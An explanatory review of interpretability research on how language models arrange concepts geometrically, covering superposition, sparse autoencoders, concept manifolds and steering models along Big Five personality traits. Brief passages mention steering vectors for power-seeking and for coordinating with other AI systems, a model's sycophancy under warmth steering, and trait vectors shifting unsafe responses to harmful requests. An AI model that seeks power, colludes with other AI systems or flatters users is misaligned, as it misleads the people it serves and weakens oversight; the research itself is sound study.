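Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using data whose correct features they knew in advance. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. For each chunk, they recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared, leaving out function words such as prepositions. This gave them about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones.

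A small network then had to compress each list f into m numbers, Wf, and rebuild the list from them. Column wᵢ of W is the direction for word i, and the network uses the same directions for storing words and for reading them back. Its estimate for word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢᵀwⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where bᵢ is a learned constant and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first term is the signal, which comes from the word itself. The sum is the interference from all the other words in the chunk.

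In the usual account of superposition, interference is noise. If words are rare and unrelated, the network does best when their directions have length about 1 and small inner products with each other, and when the bias bᵢ is negative so that the ReLU removes the remaining interference.

Correlated words allow a different solution. If "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appeared in the same chunks, the network could give both words the same direction, with a squared length of 0.5. When both are present, each receives 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, for a total of 1, and when both are absent, each receives 0. One dimension then stores two words without error. However, a chunk mentioning only "Lennon" would wrongly give 0.5 for both.

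Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and derive a general version for a network without the ReLU. After subtracting averages, the best such network projects the data onto its first m principal components. If those components contain all the variation in the data, the interference on word i equals

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

which is exactly what the signal lacks. Real text has some variation outside the first m components, so some harmful interference remains, and a network with a ReLU can use it to suppress false positives.

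Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours the shared solution. The squared lengths total about d if each of d words has its own direction of length 1, but only m under a projection onto m dimensions. For Lennon and McCartney the totals are 2 and 1, and for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions they are 10,000 and 1,000.

The trained networks relied on related words. On held-out text, one network's reconstructions explained more than half of the variation in "Beatles" and in the band members' surnames, although the network could barely reconstruct any of these words when it was the only word in the input. The other words improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the held-out chunks containing "Beatles". Making the "Beatles" direction perpendicular to all the others, without lengthening it, would leave only the signal term, and the network would barely reconstruct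 the word.

### The circle of months

In WikiText, January appears with February and December more often than with August. When Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the data's entries for the twelve months, the months formed a circle in the first two components. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that formed the same circle. No two of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder trained on the network's activations recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

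The months form a circle, and seasonal words lie near the months they accompany. "Christmas" is near "December", so a mention of December raises the estimate for "Christmas". When a chunk of text lists all twelve months, those on opposite sides of the circle have opposite effects on the estimate, and these nearly cancel. Twelve perpendicular directions of equal length would all be equally far apart, so they would not encode the order of the months.

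The structure fades when the network has more dimensions. In a simulation with twelve features correlated in a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged the features in opposite pairs, and those with twelve made all the directions perpendicular. In the networks trained on text, words with similar meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, although weight decay restored the clusters. Even in a network with 800 dimensions, linear decoding was good enough for only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder.

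*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of next-word prediction, using data generated from yes-or-no concepts that influenced one another at random. Given enough dimensions, the models learned nearly perpendicular directions for the concepts, whether or not the concepts depended on each other. So a right angle between two directions may only mean that the network had room to store the concepts separately, and the concepts can still be related.

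Language models probably have far more concepts than dimensions, so the crowded networks are the better comparison. But Prieto and colleagues studied networks much simpler than language models. They also found the clusters and the circle in a two-layer transformer (language models are also transformers), though they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is nearly the same task the simpler networks had.

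A sensible arrangement of words doesn't guarantee that the network can reconstruct them accurately. Words it reconstructed poorly (R² below 0.3) still clustered by topic. The network placed an astronomy word among other astronomy words without storing enough information to identify it.

### Concepts inside other concepts

General and specific concepts are correlated by definition. Every corgi is a dog, so if a share p of some photographs show dogs and a share q show corgis, the covariance of the two labels is

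q − pq = q(1 − p)

The covariance between "dog" and "corgi" is positive unless every photograph shows a dog or none shows a corgi. Choosing different photographs therefore cannot make the two concepts uncorrelated while both still vary. Their scores can be uncorrelated only if at least one axis measures something other than its original concept.

Right angles can still play a part. Park and colleagues' follow-up paper on categories proposed that a language model represents a specific concept as a sum. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write it as

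corgi = dog + (corgi given dog)

where the part in brackets is what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. On this proposal the two parts are perpendicular, but the complete corgi direction is not perpendicular to the dog direction. If the parts are equally long, the cosine between "corgi" and "dog" is 0.71. Forcing those two directions apart would leave only the part in brackets on the axis labelled "corgi", much as the verbal group factor is only what remains of verbal ability after removing general ability.

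Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turn this into a condition on a whole dictionary of directions, which they call conditional orthogonality. Each direction dᵢ belongs to a level ℓ(i) of the hierarchy, and

dᵢᵀdⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Directions on the same level can be at any angle to each other. For example, if three breeds of dog lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on "dog", the cosine between any two of the directions from the centre to the corners would be −0.5.

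Chen and colleagues suggested letting axes correlate within a topic. In a hierarchy, the axes are grouped by level instead, so the direction for "dog" is perpendicular to the direction for what "corgi" adds to it, even though both belong to the same topic. Their scores still correlate, because the corgi part is present only when "dog" is. Hierarchies are therefore a good argument against making all scores uncorrelated, but a weaker one against making directions perpendicular.

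### Matching pursuit

An ordinary SAE computes all its feature scores from the activation in one pass. Costa and colleagues replace that pass with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one feature at a time:

1. Start with the activation, after subtracting a learned constant, and call it the residual r.
2. Take the inner product of r with every direction in the dictionary, and pick the direction d with the largest result.
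3. Use that inner product as the feature's score, and add the score times d to the reconstruction.
4. Subtract the same amount from the residual, leaving r − (dᵀr)d.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the reconstruction has the desired number of features.

All directions have length 1, so dᵀ(r − (dᵀr)d) = 0. This means the new residual is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next feature has to explain something else.

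Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 0) for the corgi-specific part and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for the greyhound-specific part. The two breed directions overlap, and both are perpendicular to "dog". A photograph of a corgi produces the activation (2, 1, 0).

| Step | Residual | Dog | Corgi part | Greyhound part | Feature picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Dog, with score 2 |
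| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Corgi part, with score 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Projecting the activation onto all three directions at once would give the greyhound part a score of 0.6. Matching pursuit gives it a score of 0 because the corgi part already accounts for that portion of the activation.

The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the most recent direction. If a later feature overlaps with an earlier one, subtracting it can put some of the earlier direction back into the residual. Costa and colleagues report that in practice the residual usually stayed nearly perpendicular to all the directions already used.

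The first test of the method used artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific concepts each. When concepts on the same level overlapped slightly or moderately, only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlaps within them. Ordinary SAEs mixed specific concepts with general ones, and a Matryoshka SAE made concepts on the same level too opposed to each other. When the overlaps were strong, matching pursuit also failed. The test favoured matching pursuit because the data had exactly the structure the method assumes.

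In a more realistic test on four pretrained vision models, the matching pursuit SAE explained more of the variation in activations than other SAEs with the same number of active features. It therefore describes the activations efficiently, but this does not establish that the models organise concepts in levels.

Costa and colleagues measured the largest total overlap between one direction and a group of others. This overlap was higher for matching pursuit than for ordinary SAEs across the whole dictionary, but lower among features active on the same input. OrtSAE penalises overlaps whether or not two features are ever active together. If the aim is to keep features from interfering with one another, overlaps between features active on the same input matter most, and a method can reduce those while leaving related directions close together.

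Costa and colleagues don't claim their method is a better SAE for every purpose. It picks each feature greedily, without accounting for later steps, and it may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy.

Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 specific features, confined to a subspace of a few dimensions. The small SAE runs only when the general feature is active, and then adds a single specific feature. One general feature responded to marriage, and its specific features included ones for divorce and engagement.

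This design reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B better than an ordinary SAE and showed less absorption. It also used more similar features for translations of the same text. Between English and French, the sets of eight most active features differed by an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. The other five language pairs showed similar improvements.

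Muchane and colleagues also use an orthogonality penalty, but they apply it to the inner product between the vector used to read one general feature and the direction of another. The penalty pushes this product toward zero, the condition that the cat and happiness probes met, so the directions themselves don't have to be perpendicular. The penalty reduced the number of features that never activate, but Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether it makes features easier to combine, as they had hoped.

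### Concepts without a single axis

Some concepts don't fit on one axis. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points around a circle, with Monday at the far right. Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate (0.62), so that coordinate alone isn't enough to identify the day. The vertical coordinate is different for every day, but its values don't follow the order of the week, because Thursday (0.43) falls between Monday (0) and Tuesday (0.78).

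The two axes are perpendicular, and over the seven days their scores are uncorrelated with equal variances, so they meet every condition that whitening imposes. But neither axis is a concept anyone would name, and the scores are far from independent because their squares always add up to 1, so it is more natural to interpret the circle as a whole.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature or a person's age, and applied principal component analysis to the model's activations. The activations lay along curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. Activations for colours formed a bowl-like surface on which hue ran in a circle. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for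 Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses these shapes.

One proposal is to describe an activation as a sum of points, each on the manifold of one concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

An SAE could represent a circle of days compactly, using a few features that span the circle's plane and are active for every day. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs and found that they instead spread each manifold over many partly redundant features. For years, some features responded to the last digit and others to a particular decade. Any one of these features alone gives a misleading picture of how the model represents time.

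The angles between features' directions are a poor guide to which features belong together. Two directions that span a circle may be perpendicular, and features for different stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Neither cosines between directions nor ordinary correlations between scores recovered the three groups.

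Two other measures worked better. One was how often a feature is active when another is. The other came from an Ising model, which estimates whether one feature's activity makes another's more or less likely after accounting for all the other features. The test covered only nine features, but the geometric argument doesn't depend on it. Researchers who don't constrain the angles between axes will still miss these relations unless they also report which features are active together.

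Other concepts combine several attributes, so they need several axes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* treats "bird" as the region of activation space where the scores for attributes such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed their thresholds. In three language models, single directions predicted animals' attributes fairly well, with F1 scores (which balance misses against false alarms) of about 82 to 83 per cent.

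In this picture, the angle between two attributes' directions has a logical meaning. Everything that eats grasses also eats plants, and the directions for these attributes lay close together. If both thresholds are zero and the directions are 20 degrees apart, the region for "eats grasses but not plants" is a 20-degree wedge of the plane they span, or about 6 per cent of it. With perpendicular directions, this impossible combination would take up a quarter of the plane. Some of the closeness must come from the method, though, because the directions were estimated from labelled animals and the two attributes have similar labels.

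### Meaning or coincidence?

Defenders of separation can reply that a network's geometry may only reflect which words tend to appear together in its training text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give this reply considerable support. They used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and measured how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. On average, this excess shrinks exponentially with the number of links between the words. For a small family tree of organisms, their fitted curve was

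1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

which gives 0.57 for words one link apart and 0.17 for words two links apart.

A table of word relations calculated from this curve alone produces a hierarchical geometry. Swapping the plant and animal branches of the tree leaves all the distances unchanged, so the main patterns of variation either treat the two branches alike or give them opposite values. The first pattern covers all the words, the second separates plants from animals, and later ones make finer splits, such as birds from fish. The word vectors of the language model Gemma 2B showed the same order.

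In the co-occurrence model, the difference between a specific and a general concept was also nearly perpendicular to the general concept. Park and colleagues' follow-up had argued that this pattern arises because it is useful for changing one concept without disturbing another. Nava and Wyart's result doesn't rule out that explanation, but it means the pattern is no longer good evidence for it.

The same mechanism presumably also produces overlaps. Text in which most nurses are women could bring "nurse" and "female" together, as other text does with "Christmas" and "December". The angle alone would not show which association is part of the concept's meaning.

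When the goal is to describe a network, however, a learned stereotype is a reason to keep the angle between the two concept directions, because someone looking for bias would want to see it. Making the directions perpendicular hides the association from the description without removing it from the network. The case for separating them is stronger when researchers want an axis that represents the concept itself, without what usually accompanies it.

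Geometry can also arise when no concepts co-occur more often than others. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state where one American city lies relative to another, such as to the north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than another. A linear probe trained on some of the cities still located the rest on the map with an R² of 0.98.

The network depended on this map. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the part of the representation that encodes coordinates and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed the coordinates, it fell to 22 per cent. To find out where an arrangement comes from, they suggest checking whether it matches how often the concepts occur together in the data. The circle of months does, so the data can explain it. The map of cities must have come from the task, because it doesn't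 match.

Experiments on language models can also test whether a relation affects the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) learned linear maps between the representations of a place and the region that contains it, such as Osaka and Japan. The maps were trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting directions identified the correct region 68 per cent of the time. Replacing one region's direction with another's made the model prefer the new region in 67 per cent of cases. For research topics, the two figures were 52 and 35 per cent. The model therefore uses these relations at least in part, regardless of their origin.

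An association inherited from the data can still be useful. A network predicts text better if it links December with Christmas, as long as new text links them too. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. In the earlier example, the network would then output McCartney at half strength for an article about Lennon alone.

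## Does separating the axes separate the behaviour?

Personality steering is a good test of separation because its concepts come from factor analysis. Researchers steer a language model along one of the Big Five traits and then measure all five in its answers. If separating the axes separates the behaviour, an extraversion vector perpendicular to the other four trait vectors should make the model more outgoing without making it kinder or calmer.

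### How researchers extract a trait direction

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, started with texts labelled as high or low on a trait, 5,000 of each per trait. They ran the texts through a language model and recorded the activations at the end of each one. At each layer, they took the usual difference in averages, here high minus low, and scaled it to length 1. They then combined the layers into one weighted average per trait and steered with that. The five directions overlapped, with these cosines:

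| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.48 |

Reversing neuroticism to make it emotional stability makes all ten cosines positive, much as almost all mental tests correlate positively. The directions seem to share a general component, which may be little more than a pleasant manner. As with the beards and neckties, some of the overlap could come from the texts, for instance if the agreeable ones also tended to sound calm.

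### Ways to make directions perpendicular

Gram-Schmidt takes the directions one at a time and subtracts from each its overlap with the earlier ones. For two vectors a and b of length 1 with cosine c, it keeps a and replaces b with b − ca, which has length √(1 − c²). Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, report a cosine of 0.87 between a vector for seeking power and one for coordinating with other AI systems. Gram-Schmidt would leave only √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49 of the second vector's length. Scaling the remainder back to length 1 doesn't restore the original vector's meaning, because the cosine between the two is also 0.49. The result depends on the order, since Gram-Schmidt changes only the vector that comes second.

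Symmetric separation avoids this by changing all the vectors at once and as little as possible. It uses the same arithmetic as symmetric whitening, with cosines in place of correlations. Softer methods remove only part of the overlap. For example, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, discussed below, includes a version of Gram-Schmidt that subtracts half as much. The table shows each method applied to the power and coordination vectors.

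| Method | Power vector and its original | Coordination vector and its original | The two new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-Schmidt, power first | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Gram-Schmidt, coordination first | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Symmetric | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Half subtraction, power first | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

All entries are cosines. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) uses another soft method, learning the vectors with a penalty on overlap. The vectors can still overlap somewhat where that improves the results, which the paper describes as useful for attributes with similar meanings.

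Perpendicular vectors can still interfere with each other when added together if their lengths differ. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found that their longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as their shortest at one layer. If two such vectors were perpendicular, their sum would have a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and only 0.34 with the shorter. Instead of adding vectors, *ORBIT* rotates the activation towards a blend of whichever traits it currently lacks, which keeps the activation's length constant. The method is called orthogonal because it uses a perpendicular basis for the space the traits span, but the trait directions in the blend can still overlap.

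### Full separation in two language models

In the 2025 study, Bhandari and colleagues tried making all five trait directions perpendicular and found that steering became substantially weaker, though they gave no figures. They therefore separated only the two pairs whose cosine exceeded 0.5 in absolute value, agreeableness with neuroticism and extraversion with openness. Their explanation is that traits share components the model needs for coherent writing, so removing those components pushes the activations outside their normal range.

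In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared the original directions with five modified versions in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B. The modifications were Gram-Schmidt, soft and hard symmetric separation, and two methods that changed only strongly overlapping pairs. The researchers steered each trait up and down while the model answered questions from a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated the traits in the answers from 1 to 5.

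Each cell below shows the difference between steering up and steering down, first for the steered trait and then for the other trait that changed most.

| Steered trait | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, perpendicular | Mistral, original | Mistral, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1, −3.5 | 2.9, −3.0 | 3.3, 3.3 | 3.1, 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9, −2.9 | 2.9, 2.6 | 2.2, −2.0 | 2.4, 2.0 |
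| Extraversion | 3.0, −3.1 | 3.0, −2.5 | 3.1, 3.3 | 3.3, 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3, 2.8 | 3.7, −3.1 | 2.7, −3.3 | 2.8, −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1, −3.1 | 3.2, −3.1 | 0.7, −1.2 | 0.1, −1.1 |
| Average size | 3.1, 3.1 | 3.1, 2.9 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.3, 2.2 |

The largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect, and full separation reduced it only slightly. The reduction is probably real, because the symmetric treatment gave the same averages of 2.9 and 2.2. Although that treatment was meant to be soft, it left cosines below 10⁻⁸, so it amounts to a second run of the hard treatment.

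Geometry alone would predict a larger drop in the side effect. Separating agreeableness from neuroticism symmetrically, with the other traits left out, changes the agreeableness vector's cosine with the original neuroticism direction from −0.55 to −0.29. If the model recognises neuroticism by projecting onto that original direction, the side effect should roughly halve. In Mistral it fell only from 3.3 to 2.3 points, and in LLaMA it rose from at most 2.8 to 3.1.

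One possible reason is that later layers connect the traits again. A model that has learned to write kind characters as calm ones can do so whatever the direction of the steering vector. The side effects were also asymmetric, which overlap between the vectors can't explain, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. With perpendicular vectors in LLaMA, steering openness changed neuroticism by −3.0 points, while steering neuroticism changed openness by −1.4.

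The experiment may also have undone some of the separation. The 2025 method, which the new study builds on, projects each trait vector onto a few principal components before using it. In LLaMA, three components captured 96 per cent of the variation among the five directions. Five vectors can't all be perpendicular in three dimensions, so if the 2026 study used a similar projection, the vectors applied to the model overlapped again.

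The ratings could be another source of side effects. The reported shifts are multiples of a tenth when openness is steered, a ninth for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and an eighth for the other two. These fractions match the number of questions the standard 44-item questionnaire has for each steered trait, so GPT-4o-mini appears to have rated all five traits from the same eight to ten answers. A judge may well rate an enthusiastic answer about painting as open, outgoing, kind and calm, and changing the vectors would not prevent that.

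Bhandari and colleagues warn that full separation can weaken steering, and estimate that the perpendicular directions kept 83 to 94 per cent of the original signal. The effect on the steered trait hardly changed, but fluency, also rated from 1 to 5, dropped more clearly. For extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. The higher figures come from the earlier study, so other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the drop.

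Gram-Schmidt did far worse in LLaMA, where the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors reduced their own traits, with effects of −3.0 and −3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the traits were processed. But order can't reverse a vector, because what is left after subtracting its overlap with earlier vectors never points against the original. They also report that the vectors retained between −1.00 and 0.63 of their signal, although true Gram-Schmidt leaves the first vector unchanged, at 1.00. A more likely cause is the matrix routine they used, QR decomposition, which can return vectors with the opposite sign. If so, this result isn't evidence against Gram-Schmidt, though its dependence on order is still a good enough reason to avoid it.

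### Steering several traits at once

Separation looks more useful when the goal is to change several traits together. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trained probes one after another and used them as steering vectors. They trained each new probe on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the earlier probes at random strengths. The earlier steering is noise that doesn't help predict the new probe's trait, so training makes the probe insensitive to it. This sharply reduced the cosines between the vectors.

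Sequential adaptive steering was tested by making LLaMA-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. The trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is to a language model, so lower values suggest more coherent writing.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independently trained probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
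| Sequentially trained probes | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Randomly chosen layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential probes moved all three traits much further and did less damage to the text. This is good evidence for the training method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of smaller cosines, because the new probes were also trained on the kind of steered activations they would later be applied to. The choice of layer mattered just as much, since steering at random layers achieved almost nothing.

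The trait combination was hard because the vectors for lower agreeableness and higher neuroticism cancel most of the movement towards extraversion. Given the cosines from the 2025 study, adding a vector of length 1 for each of the three changes would move an activation 1.3 units away from agreeableness and 1.1 towards neuroticism, but only 0.3 towards extraversion. Extraversion also changed least with both kinds of probe.

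*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) analyses such conflicts in a simplified linear model. It proves that if two trait vectors have a positive cosine, a lower strength for the second is enough to express both traits. If the cosine is negative, no strength for the second works for both. But the proof fixes the first vector's strength at 1. For extraversion and neuroticism, with a cosine of −0.46, raising both strengths to 1/(1 − 0.46) = 1.85 would give each trait its full effect in a model that reads traits by projection. However, stronger steering tends to make the text less fluent.

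### Keeping the overlap and changing the coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues also call their method orthogonal, but it leaves the steering directions as they are and changes how to measure the amount of each trait. For two directions a and b, they write the part of the activation that lies in their plane as

z₁a + z₂b

and treat z₁ and z₂ as the amounts of the two traits. As with the earlier cat and happiness probes, moving along a then changes z₁ and leaves z₂ alone, so the axes can stay oblique.

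Adding a multiple of the vector a gives the same activation in either set of coordinates, but the choice of coordinates matters when setting a trait to a chosen level. Suppose both traits start at 0, and we want to set power to 1 while keeping coordination at 0. After a step of length 1 along the power direction, the projection onto the coordination direction is 0.87. Moving back along the coordination direction to bring this to 0 reduces the power projection to 0.24. In the oblique coordinates, coordination is still 0 after the first step, so it needs no correction and the traits can be set in either order.

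The main test used Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power or wealth. The score is the model's preference for the answer that shows the trait. The table averages results over ten pairs of a measured trait and a second trait, with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87. Sensitivity is how much the measured trait's score varies as the second trait's strength changes, so lower is better. Range is how far steering can move the measured trait's score while the second trait is held low or high.

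| Method | Sensitivity | Range, second trait low | Range, second trait high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding vectors | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting levels by projection | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting levels in oblique coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement came from setting levels instead of adding vectors, and the oblique coordinates mainly removed the dependence on order. The oblique coordinates mattered more in written answers, which another model rated from 0 to 10. The average ranges for these answers were 1.9 and 2.8 for adding vectors, 0.1 and 0.2 for projection, and 2.2 and 3.3 for oblique coordinates. The results did not fully carry over to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its multiple-choice range was wider than with adding vectors when the second trait was low (0.69 versus 0.54), but narrower when it was high (0.38 versus 0.62).

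Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to make a model warm without making it sycophantic, as they would want a therapy chatbot to be. Without steering, the model scored 61.5 for warmth and 85.0 for sycophancy. Adding vectors meant to raise warmth and lower sycophancy reduced both, to 30.0 and 51.5. With the oblique coordinates, warmth was 43.0 at the same level of sycophancy, which was still well below the unsteered score. They suspect the cause is the training data, which had hardly any examples that were warm but not sycophantic, a gap that better coordinates can't fill.

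### Overlapping vectors that combine predictably

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let their vectors overlap and asked whether the side effects were predictable. They extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, by instructing Qwen2.5-7B to show or avoid a trait while answering questions. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, although the cosine was 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.60 between nervous and careless.

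Steering with the nervous vector raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. It also raised carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, which is 18 per cent of the rise in nervousness. At half that strength, the nervous vector raised carelessness by 7.7 points, and a vector for inventiveness raised it by 0.7. Adding both increases to the starting score of 2.8 gives 11.2, which matches the score observed when the two vectors were used together. This is a weak test of whether side effects add, because the inventiveness vector barely changed carelessness.

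In another experiment, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector constant and varied the compassionate one. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, while agreeableness ranged from 85.3 to 98.4 at the layer they normally used. That suggests the two traits can vary separately, though agreeableness started so high that the vector could not raise it much further.

Some side effects fall outside the Big Five. Without steering, the model gave unsafe responses to 25.3 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests. The careless vector raised this to 29.1 per cent and the inventive vector to 29.8, while the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1. Making the trait vectors perpendicular to each other does not prevent such changes.

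### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Vectors | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, 2026 | Perpendicular | Largest change in an unsteered trait | About as large as the intended change |
| Hoppe and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular through training | Three steered traits at once | All three moved as intended |
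| Ogasawara and colleagues | Overlapping, with oblique coordinates | Influence of a second steered trait | 45 per cent lower |
| Feng and colleagues | Overlapping | Change in one chosen unsteered trait | 18 per cent of the intended change |

Steering three traits together can succeed even if the other two change a lot. Hoppe and colleagues describe interference with the untargeted traits as minimal, but they show the results for those traits only in a chart.

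The first and last rows conflict. Both studies include nervousness (neuroticism) and carelessness (low conscientiousness). In LLaMA with perpendicular vectors, steering neuroticism changed conscientiousness 77 per cent as much as it changed neuroticism. In Qwen with overlapping vectors, the figure was 18 per cent. The side effect was much smaller where the vectors overlapped, so overlap can't be the main reason for the difference.

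The models differ, but the measurements probably matter more. Feng and colleagues used a separate scoring guide for each trait and checked their automated ratings against three human experts, with an average correlation of 0.91. They also extracted their vectors by changing the instructions while keeping the questions the same, which removes differences in topic. Context could also explain some of the gap. According to *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the effects of personality vectors depend strongly on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt override them. Different steering vectors can also produce the same behaviour, so the cosine between two particular vectors is not a fixed property of the traits. Applying both scoring methods to the same steered answers would settle much of this.

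### When the traits also correlate in people

Some side effects of steering may be realistic, because personality traits also correlate in people. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 language models and found that the traits changed together. They point out that the Big Five also form two groups in people. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to go together (psychologists call this group stability), as do extraversion and openness (plasticity). The steered models did not reproduce these groups.

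The size of a side effect also helps show whether it is realistic. If two traits correlate 0.3 among people, someone one standard deviation higher on the first is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher on the second. A realistic side effect would then be about 30 per cent of the intended effect, assuming both scales have the same spread. The largest side effects in the 2026 study by Bhandari and colleagues were close to 100 per cent, so most of that change was unrealistic, even if some of it was not. Side effects that large would be realistic only if the traits correlated so strongly that nobody would count them as five separate traits.

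We also can't infer from a correlation among people what would happen if one trait changed. Kind people may be calmer on average even if kindness doesn't make anyone calm. Saucier's nearly uncorrelated Big Five scales show that researchers can measure the traits more separately by choosing items for that purpose, but not that a model can express them separately.

Whether a side effect is an error depends on what the steering is for. A researcher who simulates a population needs traits to correlate as they do in people, and perpendicular vectors that worked perfectly would produce too many unusual characters. In a therapy chatbot, a link between warmth and sycophancy is a fault however common it is in people, because patients sometimes need to hear that they are wrong. Separating those two traits is a harder test than the earlier swaps of one first name for another.

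## Can the data show which axes are the right ones?

Covariances alone can't determine how to rotate the axes, but the data also contain other information, such as how often two factors take extreme values on the same input. This information can sometimes determine which axes are right.

### How heavy tails fix the axes

Suppose two independent factors are each zero on 90 per cent of inputs and otherwise equal to 3.16 or −3.16, so each has a variance of 1. Both are nonzero on only 1 per cent of inputs, so a scatter plot looks like a cross, with nearly all the points on an axis. Every rotation of the axes gives uncorrelated scores with variance 1, but only one lines up with the arms of the cross.

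Kurtosis puts a number on this. For a score with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of the fourth power. A normal (Gaussian) distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and distributions with heavier tails have more. If both factors have kurtosis κ, then rotating the axes by an angle θ gives scores with kurtosis

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

| Rotation away from the true axes | Factors that are usually zero | Normal factors | Factors that are always 1 or −1 |
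|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 22.5° | 8.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 45° | 6.5 | 3 | 2.0 |

In the first and last columns, the kurtosis identifies the true axes. With normal factors, the kurtosis is the same at every angle, and no other statistic could identify the axes either. James Clerk Maxwell proved in 1860 that independent variables have the same joint distribution at every angle only if they are normal.

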